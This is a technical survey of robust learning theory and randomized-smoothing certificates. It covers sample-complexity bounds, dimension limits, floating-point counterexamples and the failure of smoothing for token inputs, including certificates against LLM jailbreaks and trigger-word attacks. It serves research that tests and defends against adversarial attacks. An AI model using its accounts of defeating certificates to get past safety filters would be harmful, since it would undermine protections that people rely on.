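Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to do well on new inputs. It assumes that training examples and new inputs come independently from the same unknown source, and that the learner works with a fixed class of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture. The VC dimension v measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and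 d + 1 for linear classifiers in d dimensions.

If some classifier in the class makes no errors, then a constant times

(v + ln(1/α)) / η

examples are enough to get an error rate of at most η on new inputs, with probability at least 1 − α. The robust version counts an error whenever some change of length up to r to the new input produces a wrong answer.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for noise training combined with a vote. Their method, perturb-and-smooth, has three steps:

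1. Replace each training input with a random point from the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around it.
2. Fit an ordinary classifier to the altered data.
3. For a new input, return the label that this classifier gives to most of the ball of radius γr around it.

The tolerance is γ. The predictor has to withstand changes of length up to r, but it is compared with the best classifier in the class at the slightly larger radius (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani and colleagues argue that this concession matters little, because nobody knows exactly how small a change must be to leave a label valid. Someone who asks for robustness at radius 0.50 would probably be just as willing to specify 0.55.

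The method can fail without tolerance. In one example on the real line, half of the data are at −1 with label 1 and the other half are at +1 with label 0. The classifiers are thresholds, and the attacker can move a point by any distance less than 1, so only a threshold at exactly 0 is robust. But the altered training points land at random between −2 and 0 and between 0 and 2, so the learner has zero probability of putting its threshold at exactly 0. If the threshold lands at 0.01, an attacker can move the point at +1 to 0.005 and change its predicted label. Voting over a symmetric interval doesn't help, because it leaves the threshold where it is.

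The failure is rather technical, because that threshold still withstands every change smaller than 0.99. With data at −1.1 and +1.1, the classes stay apart at a tolerance of 0.1, and any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 is good enough.

### Why the bound is exponential in the dimension

The vote at an attacked input uses a small ball of radius γr, which lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around the original input. In d dimensions, the small ball fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^d of the larger one. If the classifier is wrong on less than (1/3)(γ/(1 + γ))^d of the larger ball, it is wrong on less than a third of every such small ball inside it, so the vote is right at every point the attacker can reach.

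The ordinary classifier therefore needs an average error on altered inputs of no more than η/3 times (γ/(1 + γ))^d. Putting this into the usual formula gives a sample size of order

v (1 + 1/γ)^O(d) / η

where the exponent is simply d for straight-line distance. At a tolerance of 0.1, the exponential factor is 121 in two dimensions and 26 billion in ten. For a CIFAR-10 picture it is about 10³¹⁹⁹, and doubling the comparison radius (γ = 1) only reduces it to about 10⁹²⁵. Ashtiani and colleagues themselves say that the method is unusable for high-dimensional data in straight-line distance.

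A learner that picks badly among the classifiers that fit its data can need that many examples. Suppose every training input is the same point x, with label 1. Let the class contain the classifier that always outputs 1 and, for every ball, a classifier that outputs 0 inside the ball and 1 outside. This class has a VC dimension of only d + 1. But the learner may return the classifier for any ball that no altered training point has hit, and in high dimensions a ball of radius γr centred at distance r from x is practically impossible to hit. If the learner returns the classifier for that ball, every vote at the ball's centre is for 0, which is the wrong label.

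### Replacing random changes with worst-case training

Ashtiani and colleagues' second algorithm removes the exponential dependence. It uses boosting, which trains a series of rough classifiers, each focused on the parts of the balls that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. The error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the number of rounds needed to make it small enough for the final smoothing step is proportional to d. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 133,000 classifiers.

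A small number of original training examples is enough to reconstruct each rough classifier. The combined predictor is therefore a compressed description of the training set, and a classic argument shows that such predictors also do well on new inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample size is

v d ln(1 + 1/γ) / η

With η² in place of η, the bound also covers classes in which no classifier is perfect. For the CIFAR-10 example, the factor of 10³¹⁹⁹ shrinks to about 7,400. This factor applies to the number of labelled examples, not to computation. The later rounds have to concentrate on extremely small regions, and finding those by random sampling would probably make the computation exponential again.

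Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, get nearly the same bound from a much simpler procedure. They find the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors under worst-case changes of length (1 + γ)r, then label each new input by the classifier's majority vote over the ball of radius γr around it. The procedure uses random changes only in the vote, not in training. A variant uses none at all. It covers the space with a grid, fits against the worst grid point near each example, and gives each new input the label of its nearest grid point.

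A final adjustment such as the vote is unavoidable in general. For every dimension and radius, Ashtiani and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 from which no learner can reliably pick a robust classifier, even with tolerance and any number of examples. A guarantee for a single network of a fixed architecture would have to hold for a proper learner, meaning one that must return a member of the class, so it needs an assumption beyond finite VC dimension.

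Two results from 2026 remove the tolerance and the dimension from the bound. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) trains classifiers against worst-case changes on many random samples of the training examples and takes a majority vote. When some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a constant times (v + ln(1/α))/η examples are enough, as in ordinary learning. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently prove the same bound with a related method, and also prove an optimal bound for classes with no perfectly robust classifier.

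Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof leaves out one training example at a time and counts how often an attacker can change the left-out example so that the vote gets it wrong. When the attacker succeeds, at least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong on the changed version, while every classifier trained with the example is right on it. A classifier's mistakes therefore indicate which examples were left out of its training. A class of VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of patterns of mistakes, so the attacker can succeed on at most 60v training examples, however many there are.

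These methods choose training examples at random and add no noise to the inputs. The difficult part is the worst-case fitting, which noise was supposed to make unnecessary. Montasser also shows that the vote may need as many as 2^(v+1) − 1 classifiers for some classes, however much data is available.

The bounds are also of little use for current networks, because v is too large. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at least of the order of its number of weights. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. Without any restriction on the class, the number of examples needed can again be exponential in the dimension. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for some data sources, even though a robust classifier exists.

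In experiments, certified accuracy improves slowly with more data, but much faster than these bounds suggest. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks whose guarantee comes from a built-in limit on their slope instead of from noise.

### Robustness to most changes

Random sampling is better suited to a weaker goal. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count a failure at an input only if more than a share ρ of the random changes around it produce a wrong answer:

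P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ, with δ drawn from a chosen distribution

With ρ = 0.01, the classifier has to be right on at least 99% of the changes, which is a weak requirement in high dimensions. For a linear classifier and changes spread evenly over a ball of radius r in 3,072 dimensions, a margin of about 4% of r is enough. Robey and colleagues prove, for two Gaussian classes, that the accuracy that must be given up for this kind of robustness shrinks as 1/√d, while the loss for full robustness doesn't vanish.

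Their training method draws several random changes for each image and puts the weight on those with the highest loss. They tested it on CIFAR-10 in 2022, with changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Noise training | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
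| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial training | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

The method that did best against random changes did worst against an attacker. Adversarial training has since improved a good deal, and *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the current record as 74% accuracy under attack, for a network trained on 300 million generated images.

Robey and colleagues also claim that their goal needs no more examples than ordinary learning, but their proposition establishes this only for specially constructed classes. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved that the claim is false in general. For every ρ, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn to this standard. In their construction, every classifier is wrong on either exactly a share ρ of the changes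 around each example or slightly more, and it fails on the examples where it is wrong on more. The extra error can be arbitrarily small and can follow any pattern across the examples, so success on the training set gives no information about other inputs.

A little tolerance solves this problem too. If the learner has to meet the standard at ρ but competes with the best classifier at a stricter level ρ*, then, apart from logarithmic factors, a sample size of order

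v / ( (ρ − ρ*)² η² )

is enough, and the learner can be proper. The dimension enters only through v. Raman and colleagues also cover plain noise training: with about v/η² examples, the error rate on noisy copies of new inputs comes within η of the lowest in the class. That is a real guarantee for a single network, but an average-case one.

### From average noise error to a robust vote

With Gaussian noise, a low average error is enough to make the vote robust in the worst case. Let a be the base classifier's error rate on noisy copies of new inputs. By the formula for the certified radius, the vote is right everywhere within r of an input if the noise error at that input is below Φ(−r/σ). The noise error can reach that level on a share of at most a/Φ(−r/σ) of inputs, since otherwise the average would exceed a. Therefore

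share of new inputs on which some change of length r defeats the vote ≤ a / Φ(−r/σ)

Ashtiani and colleagues' proof has the same structure, but their bound divides the average error by an exponentially small number. By contrast, Φ(−r/σ) is 0.16 for r = σ and 0.023 for r = 2σ in any dimension. Together with Raman and colleagues' result for noise training, this gives a guarantee for the whole procedure, with a sample size that depends on the dimension only through v.

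The difficulty is now in the assumptions about the data. Perturb-and-smooth never moves an input further than (1 + γ)r, so it only requires that some classifier in the class be robust at that distance. Gaussian noise with σ = r has a length of about r√d, or 55r for a CIFAR-10 picture, and the class has to contain a classifier that is still accurate on inputs with that much noise. For a linear classifier, a margin of a few σ is enough, which is why Rajput and colleagues could use noise much longer than the margin. For photographs, noise of length r√d destroys much of the picture.

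Ford and colleagues' 2019 test results show how quickly the bound weakens. At σ = 0.025, their network was right on 94.8% of noisy test pictures, so the vote should be right everywhere within 0.025 for at least 67% of new pictures. At σ = 0.25, it was right on 62.2%, and the bound on the share of pictures where the vote fails somewhere within 0.25 is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Counting the votes for each picture separately gives far better results, because it can identify the pictures on which the network makes few errors.

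## Limits set by dimension and by the choice of distance

The Gaussian radius formula gives an L2 distance and does not contain the dimension. Attackers often work under a different limit, which lets them change every value in a picture by a small amount. Under that limit, the same L2 radius covers smaller changes to each value as pictures get larger.

### What an L2 radius means for each pixel

If each of d coordinates changes by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√d. A certificate with L2 radius R therefore covers every change with an L-infinity size below R/√d. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, √d is 388, so an L2 radius of 1 covers a change of 0.0026 in every value, or 0.66 of one grey level on a 0-to-255 scale. An 8-bit image can't record a change that small, and an attacker who changes every value by one level already exceeds the certified radius.

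Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, mention 8 and 16 grey levels as widely studied attack sizes. Covering 8 levels on ImageNet requires an L2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, where √d is only 55, covering 8 levels requires a radius of 1.74.

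### Noise for other distances

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other distances. Most of the candidate distances are Lp distances. The Lp length of a change is found by raising the size of the change in each coordinate to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. L1 length is therefore the sum of the sizes of the changes. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and in the limit, L-infinity, the length equals the size of the largest change.

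In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) worked out which shape of noise suits each distance. For L1, the best shape is a cube. Using noise spread evenly over a cube, they certified 42% of ImageNet pictures at L1 radius 2, compared with 26% for the Laplace noise used before. At radius 4 the figures were 25% and 14%. For L-infinity, the ideal shape is a complicated polytope that a sphere approximates well, and spherical noise did better than cubic noise in their tests. There is therefore little to gain by replacing Gaussian noise for L-infinity, and in 2020 three groups proved that this holds for every Lp distance with p above 2.

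### How much noise a per-pixel guarantee needs

Blum and colleagues start from the overlap between noise distributions. Suppose a certificate has to hold for every base classifier whenever class A leads the runner-up by more than a share δ of the vote. They prove that the noise then has to satisfy

variance of the noise in a coordinate ≥ constant × ε² d^(1−2/p) (1 − δ)/δ²

for at least 99% of the coordinates, where ε is the Lp radius. At p = 2 the dimension drops out. For L-infinity the variance has to grow in proportion to d, and the standard deviation in proportion to √d.

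A shortened version of their proof for L-infinity takes three steps:

1. For every allowed change v, the noise around x and the noise around x + v must have an overlap of at least 1 − δ. Otherwise some set of points would separate the two distributions so well that one could build a base classifier from it whose vote changes.
2. Let v change every coordinate by either +ε or −ε, so that its length is L = ε√d. Let Z be the component of the noise along v. If Z were nearly always smaller than L/2, this component alone would reveal which of the two inputs a noisy copy came from. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number strays far from zero, makes this precise: the overlap is at most 8/L² times the average of Z². So the average of Z² is at least (1 − δ)L²/8.
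3. Average over all possible patterns of plus and minus signs. The average of Z² is then the squared length of the noise divided by d, which is the mean square of the noise per coordinate. It must therefore be at least ε²d(1 − δ)/8.

(Blum and colleagues add up perpendicular directions in the last step, which also covers finite p.) For perturbations of 8 grey levels on ImageNet and a vote of 90% to 10%, the noise level in a typical pixel value must be at least 1.9, when the picture's values lie between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise needs 9.5. Even if some other distribution reached the minimum, very little of the picture would remain.

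The requirement is weaker for nearly unanimous votes. With a lead of 99.9%, the same calculation gives a required noise level of only 0.14, so the requirement doesn't rule out useful certificates for pictures that a network recognises almost perfectly under noise. Blum and colleagues also describe independent noise that meets the requirement as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are fairly common. This is an overstatement, because Gaussian noise isn't heavy-tailed and also meets the requirement when σ is large enough.

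### The same limit under different assumptions

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that every coordinate gets independent noise from the same distribution. If the noise level stays fixed, the largest certifiable Lp radius falls as 1/d^(1/2−1/p), which for L-infinity is 1/√d. A base classifier that adds up all the coordinates shows why. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, which typically varies by σ√d, while a change of ε in every coordinate moves the sum by εd. A change of a few times σ/√d per coordinate can therefore overturn a clear majority.

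Yang and colleagues show that both results still hold for certificates that use only vote shares, however the noise distribution varies between inputs. They need an assumption about accuracy, because extremely wide noise gives every input nearly the same votes, which makes the classifier robust but useless. They therefore require that for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier has noticeably different vote shares. This requirement is very mild, because the classifier can be different for each pair. The certified Lp radius is then at most a constant times d^(1/p−1/2) for p above 2, the same rate as before.

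The proof treats smoothing as a map that assigns a noise distribution to each input. A useful scheme has to send nearby inputs to distributions that are close in total variation distance, and distant inputs to distributions that are far apart. Mathematicians had already shown that any such map from a space with L-infinity distance must distort distances by a factor that grows as √d, where d is the input dimension.

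The theorem does not specify its constants and applies only when A's share exceeds one half by less than some fixed amount. It also assumes two classes, but Yang and colleagues point out that existing certificates use only the top two classes. Since Gaussian noise achieves the limiting rate for every p, dividing the L2 radius by √d gives close to the best certificate obtainable from vote shares alone.

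### Why the L2 limit does not contradict the Gaussian theorem

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, found a factor of 1/√d even for L2 distance, which seems to conflict with a radius formula that has no dimension in it. Their bound holds for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin:

L2 radius < (5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹( pA / (1 − 0.0000005) )

Here Ψ⁻¹(q) is the radius of the ball around the input that contains a share q of the noise. The bound compares the certified radius with the length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10 and pA = 0.9, the ball has a radius of 56.3σ, so the bound is about 5.1σ. The theorem certifies a radius of 1.28σ, well below the bound.

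The certified L2 radius shrinks with dimension only if the noise has a fixed total length. Wu and colleagues illustrate their bound with σ = 1/√d, which fixes that length at about 1 and makes the noise in each pixel fainter as the image grows. Broadly, the radius can't exceed a small fraction of the noise length, and this fraction falls as 1/√d.

Whether dimension limits robustness depends on how much noise larger images can tolerate. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) recounts an argument by Cohen and colleagues that higher-resolution images can tolerate stronger noise. Doubling the width and height of a photograph replaces each pixel with four similar ones. Averaging the four halves the noise, so an ideal classifier could tolerate twice the noise level σ. Its L2 radius would double, as would √d, so the change it withstands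 in each pixel would stay the same.

Real networks fall well short of this. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports ordinary certificates for noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so covering the same change per value takes seven times the L2 radius. A change of 1.15 grey levels per value corresponds to a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy was 56.1%, and 1.75 on ImageNet, where it was 17.6%. Some of the difference in accuracy comes from ImageNet's thousand classes.

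### A second vote with different noise

All these limits apply to certificates that use only the vote shares from one kind of noise. The worst base classifier in the Gaussian proof is a half-space, and in high dimensions a half-space misclassifies copies with short noise about as often as copies with long noise. If a second vote shows that the network is nearly always right on the copies with shorter noise, the half-space is no longer consistent with the votes, and the certified radius can grow.

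Li, Zhang and colleagues call this double sampling. On ImageNet, their second vote uses the same noise as the first but cuts it off at a maximum length. A numerical search then finds the worst base classifier consistent with both vote shares. The room for improvement can be large. For the classifier that is right only within 5.71 of x, the vote stays correct out to about six times the distance the ordinary certificate guarantees.

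They prove that the L2 radius can grow with dimension. If the network makes no errors at all on a fixed share of the shortest Gaussian noise, then in sufficiently high dimensions

L2 radius ≥ 0.02σ√d

Dividing the L2 radius by √d gives an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ for images of any size, or about two and a half grey levels at σ = 0.5. The theorem also requires modified Gaussian noise whose length varies widely. Ordinary Gaussian noise has almost the same length every time, so even a moderate shift of the input moves nearly all the noisy copies out of the region where the network is known to be right.

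No finite sample can prove that a network makes no errors in a region, and this removes most of the method's theoretical advantage. In simulations by Li, Zhang and colleagues, sampling error quickly suppressed the growth of the certified radius with √d, although double sampling still certified larger radii than the usual method. They also concede that standard Gaussian noise, with strong training and the ordinary certificate, does as well or slightly better overall. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) later tightened the constants with another family of noise and reported gains of up to 6.4% in certified accuracy on ImageNet.

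### Splitting the image in two

Because neighbouring pixels are so alike, half of them are often enough to recognise a picture. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide every block of two by two pixels along its diagonals to make two smaller pictures. Each has its own classifier and its own vote, and the class with the largest combined share wins. (Sun and colleagues' method of the same name is unrelated.)

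Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares for class A in the two votes, and suppose an attacker changes the halves by lengths a and b. By the usual half-space argument, A still has more than half of the combined vote if

a + b < σ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

The halves share no pixels, so the whole change has length √(a² + b²), and a + b is at most √2 times that. The certified radius is therefore

R = (σ/√2) ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

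If the classifier for each half of the picture gets the same share as a single classifier on the full picture, the radius is √2 times larger. But the full-picture classifier has twice as many pixels to use, so it should get a higher share. For a linear classifier with two equally informative halves, that higher share exactly cancels the √2, and both methods certify the true margin. Any gain in practice has to come from networks that don't make full use of the redundancy between pixels.

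There does seem to be some gain. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with each L2 radius also converted into a change to every pixel value:

| Method and training | L2 radius | Grey levels | Ordinary certificate | New certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double sampling, noise training | 2.0 | 1.3 | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| Double sampling, consistency penalty | 2.0 | 1.3 | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| Dual smoothing, noise training | 0.5 | 0.33 | 48.4% | 52.0% |
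| Dual smoothing, consistency penalty | 0.5 | 0.33 | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| Dual smoothing, denoiser | 0.5 | 0.33 | 46.2% | 53.4% |

The dual smoothing figures come from 500 images, so a gain of four points is only about 20 images. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gains at radius 0.5 were 7.8, 2.0 and 10.1 points for the same three kinds of training. Xia and colleagues also report 21.0% for dual smoothing against 0% for ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at radius 2.0 with noise training, but ordinary smoothing got 0% because they gave it a σ of at most 0.5, which is too small for that radius. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 19% at that radius with a larger σ.

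Xia and colleagues describe their upper bound as falling at the slower rate of 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two halves. With equal halves this is 2√2/√d, so the bound still scales as 1/√d. Neither method comes close to 8 grey levels.

### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Another way to raise the vote shares is to discard some of the noisy copies before counting, such as those on which the network is unsure or those that violate a known constraint on valid inputs. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting the share among the remaining copies into the usual formula can produce a false certificate. If nine copies in ten are discarded and A gets 90% of the rest, A has won only 9% of all the copies. The Gaussian proof controls the 9% but not the 90%, because the number of copies that survive also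 changes when the input moves.

Their simplest counterexample is on a line. With σ = 1, a program labels noisy copies below −1 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. For an input at −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the votes from the remaining copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Including the discarded copies in the total gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

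Khilji and colleagues found the same failure in a released CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps a copy only if the network's confidence is above 0.9. The classifier's formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.07% at radius 0.5, while a valid calculation gave 32.02%. They attacked 128 images and confirmed 12 label changes inside the reported radii.

The formula remains valid when the retained region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For some other regions, a limit on how widely the retained noise spreads is enough for a certificate based on Rényi divergence. In the main test with such a region, this method certified 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 when the discarded copies stayed in the total. Ordinary smoothing without a filter certified 948. The work is a useful correction to filtered votes, but it brings no gain over ordinary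 smoothing in these tests and doesn't affect the dependence on dimension.

### Rounding errors in the computer

Every proof so far assumes exact real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near zero. A noisy copy can therefore contain information about the original input that exact arithmetic would not leave. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding noise to a pixel value of 1 always gives a multiple of 2⁻²⁴ if the result lies between 0 and 1. Adding noise to a pixel value of 0 can give small results with finer digits. A base classifier could use those digits to tell the two inputs apart, even where their noise distributions overlap under the theorem's assumptions.

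Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a working counterexample from this. Standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although there was an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary image network is unlikely to cause this failure by accident, but the theorem guarantees a radius for any base classifier, including one from a supplier who wants its certificates to fail.

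Certificates that don't use noise have a related problem, because rounding can make the calculated radius slightly too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that search for an adversarial example just inside the claimed radius. In one of two settings, the attacks succeeded for more than 50% of random linear classifiers, and at rates of up to 23% for a linear classifier on MNIST and 15% for a neural network. Rates were lower in the other setting, but above zero. The paper proposes fixing the problem with interval arithmetic, which carries a guaranteed lower and upper limit through every step of the calculation.

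For smoothing, Voráček and Hein replace the continuous noise with noise on a discrete grid. Pixel values in an 8-bit image lie on such a grid, so the program can add the noise without rounding and calculate the probabilities for the noise it actually uses. The guarantee then assumes only a source of fair coin flips. Voráček and Hein report essentially the same speed as before, and certificates very similar to the unsound ones for the image classifiers they tested. Khilji and colleagues had not adopted this repair in September 2026. In their main test, they protected the step from vote counts to radius against rounding, but not the generation of the noise or the calculations inside the network.

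## Why the Gaussian guarantee does not carry over to tokens

Smoothing can cope with inputs that come in steps. Voráček and Hein added noise to pixel values on an 8-bit grid and still got certificates. But the values on that grid have an order, and neighbouring values look almost the same. The Gaussian theorem relies on three properties of images:

- Adding noise to an input gives another input that the classifier can read.
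- An input can change by a very small amount.
- The noise distributions around two neighbouring inputs overlap heavily.

None of them holds for a sequence of tokens.

### Token numbers are labels

Each token in a language model's vocabulary has a number, which the model uses only to look up a row in a table. Unrelated words such as "good" and "Tuesday" could have the neighbouring numbers 500 and 501. Shuffling all the numbers and rearranging the rows to match would leave the model's answers exactly the same. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) points out that words have no numerical relationship to one another. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls Gaussian noise ill-defined for token inputs.

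One could still add Gaussian noise to the token numbers and round the results. The theorem would hold, because the rounding can count as the first step of the base classifier, but the replacements it covered would depend on how the tokens happened to be numbered. A certificate with a radius of 5 would guarantee that replacing "good" with "Tuesday" leaves the answer unchanged if their numbers differed by less than 5. It would cover "great" only if its number were also that close to the number for "good".

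The smallest possible edit to a text is one whole token, which removes most of the benefit of the tolerance γ in Ashtiani and colleagues' guarantee. With r = 1 token and γ = 0.1, the comparison classifier has to withstand changes of up to 1.1 tokens, which in practice means one token. The final vote would be taken over inputs within 0.1 tokens of the original text, and the only such input is the original itself. The tolerance has an effect only if γr is at least 1. A tolerance of 0.1 is therefore enough for r = 10, but r = 1 needs a tolerance of at least 1, so the comparison classifier has to withstand changes of two tokens instead of one.

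The overlap is limited for the same reason. With Gaussian noise, it approaches one as the change shrinks, and a change of length 0.1σ leaves an overlap of 0.96. With tokens, the smallest possible change is one swap, and the overlap then depends on how often the noise hides that position. If the noise masks each token 20% of the time, one swap leaves an overlap of 0.2, however similar the two words are.

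### Noise on the embeddings

The obvious fix is to add the noise after the language model has turned each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers learned so that words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. A text of N tokens becomes N vectors, and Gaussian noise can be added to those just as it can to an image. *Text-CRS* does this to protect against inserted words, using the same radius formula as Cohen and colleagues.

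The theorem holds for the vectors. An attacker, however, types words, so the only points that matter are the embeddings of other texts. If a swap moves one position by an L2 distance D, then r swaps of the same size move the whole input by

√(D² + D² + … + D²) = √r × D

and a certificate of radius R covers them only if √r × D is below R. If R is smaller than the distance from every token in the text to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, then no substitution stays inside the certified ball. The certificate is true and empty. Any classifier, however fragile, gives a constant answer on a set that contains only one text.

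Some published certificates cover no token swaps. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies how BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, distributes its attention over the words of a sentence. The certificates are calculated from the weights, without a vote, and cover changes of up to 0.001 or 0.002 in every coordinate of the embeddings. The nearest other token is always at least 0.030 away in L-infinity distance, with a median of 0.106. The paper's own calibration shows that the certified ball reaches at most 7% of the way to the closest possible swap.

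Stability was harder to prove in a region that contains other texts, spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. Two attention heads (the components that determine which words influence which) had passed every test on the small ball, which contains no other texts. On the paraphrase region, the word with the most attention was provably stable in 43–57% of cases for one head and 0–57% for the other.

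*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a simple linear classifier for toxic comments, again without smoothing. The certified L-infinity radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling, so it is unlikely to cover many real edits, even though the paper describes shifts in the embeddings as capturing synonyms and paraphrases.

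The radii in *Text-CRS* are large enough to reach some other words. Its measurements cover 65,713 words in two sets of embeddings:

| Embeddings | Radius | Neighbours considered | Share within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.2 | 3 closest | about 7% |
| BERT | 2 | 5 closest | about 53% |
| BERT | 2 | 50 closest | about 11% |

The BERT certificates therefore cover some word swaps, but few. Even when only one word is swapped, the ball excludes nearly nine in ten of the fifty closest words, which are themselves less than a thousandth of the vocabulary. If two words each move by a distance of 2, the text moves by 2.83, and the certificate no longer applies.

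More noise gives a larger radius, up to a point. The highest level in those experiments is σ = 1.5, where 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 5.7, enough for eight swaps of length 2. But at that noise level a BERT classifier for film reviews was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Training it first on weak noise raised its accuracy to 84%. Shrinking the embeddings so that more words fall within the radius doesn't help, because the same noise then makes the words harder to tell apart and lowers the vote shares.

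Inserting a word causes a further problem because every later word moves along by one place. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) calculates what the *Text-CRS* certificate for insertions would have to cover. With a fixed text length of n, a word inserted at the very beginning causes position changes that add up to 2(n − 1). The method can certify a total of at most n, even with a unanimous vote, so it cannot cover this insertion in any text longer than two words. The embedding part also fails, because r arbitrary insertions need a radius of √r times the largest distance between two embeddings, and the published radii are too small even for r = 1. The certificate can still cover a similar word inserted near the end, but it gives no guarantee against one arbitrary insertion.

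### One trigger word and the one-half obstacle

The alternative is noise that masks, deletes or replaces whole tokens. It makes sense for text, but it has to be very heavy.

Suppose each token survives the noise with probability k > 1/2, and a base classifier outputs B if its input contains the word "zebra" and A otherwise. Let x be a text without that word.

1. If the noise masks or deletes tokens, no noisy copy of x contains "zebra", so A wins 100% of the vote.
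2. An attacker replaces one token of x with "zebra".
3. The new word survives in a share k of the copies, and the base classifier answers B on all of them. Since k is above one half, the vote changes to B.

A certificate that uses only vote shares must also be valid for this base classifier, so it cannot cover an arbitrary change to a single token, even when the vote is unanimous. The vote is tied at k = ½, so the noise has to remove each token from more than half of the copies.

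The argument needs a small adjustment when the noise replaces tokens at random, because "zebra" can then appear by chance. We can use a base classifier that reacts only to "zebra" at the attacked position. If all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely replacements, a noisy copy of x has "zebra" at that position with probability at most 1/50,000. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

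The requirement is stricter when the vote is not unanimous. One swap leaves an overlap of 1 − k, so A can lose up to k of the vote. With two classes, A keeps its majority only if

pA − k > ½

With 90% of the vote, k has to be below 0.4, so the noise must remove more than 60% of the tokens.

The Gaussian theorem certified a larger radius than the overlap alone, but masking allows no such gain. Gaussian noise can reach every point from every input, so moving the input changes how likely each point is but makes none impossible. Masked copies fall into two groups, those that hide the attacked position and those that show it. Copies that hide it are equally likely before and after the swap, while copies that show the old word cannot occur afterwards. The worst base classifier assigns all the copies that disappear to A. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized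 Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this grouping as the reason discrete noise has no simple radius formula like the Gaussian one.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) proves a matching result for attackers who may only swap words for listed synonyms. Each class's share changes by at most one minus the smallest overlap, so the guarantee requires the winner to lead the runner-up by more than twice that amount. The paper also shows that these bounds cannot be improved without knowing more about the base classifier. A lead cannot exceed 100%, so the overlap must be above one half here too. However, the noise replaces words with related words, so two synonyms can have a large overlap even if each is usually replaced.

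The obstacle appears in experiments by Huang and colleagues, who deleted words at random from news articles in two datasets, LUN and SatNews, and measured how many word edits the vote provably withstood. With half of the words deleted, the vote classified 99.29% of the LUN articles correctly, but the median certified radius was zero, so a typical article had no certificate against even one edit. With 60% deleted, the median was one edit. The medians for SatNews were the same.

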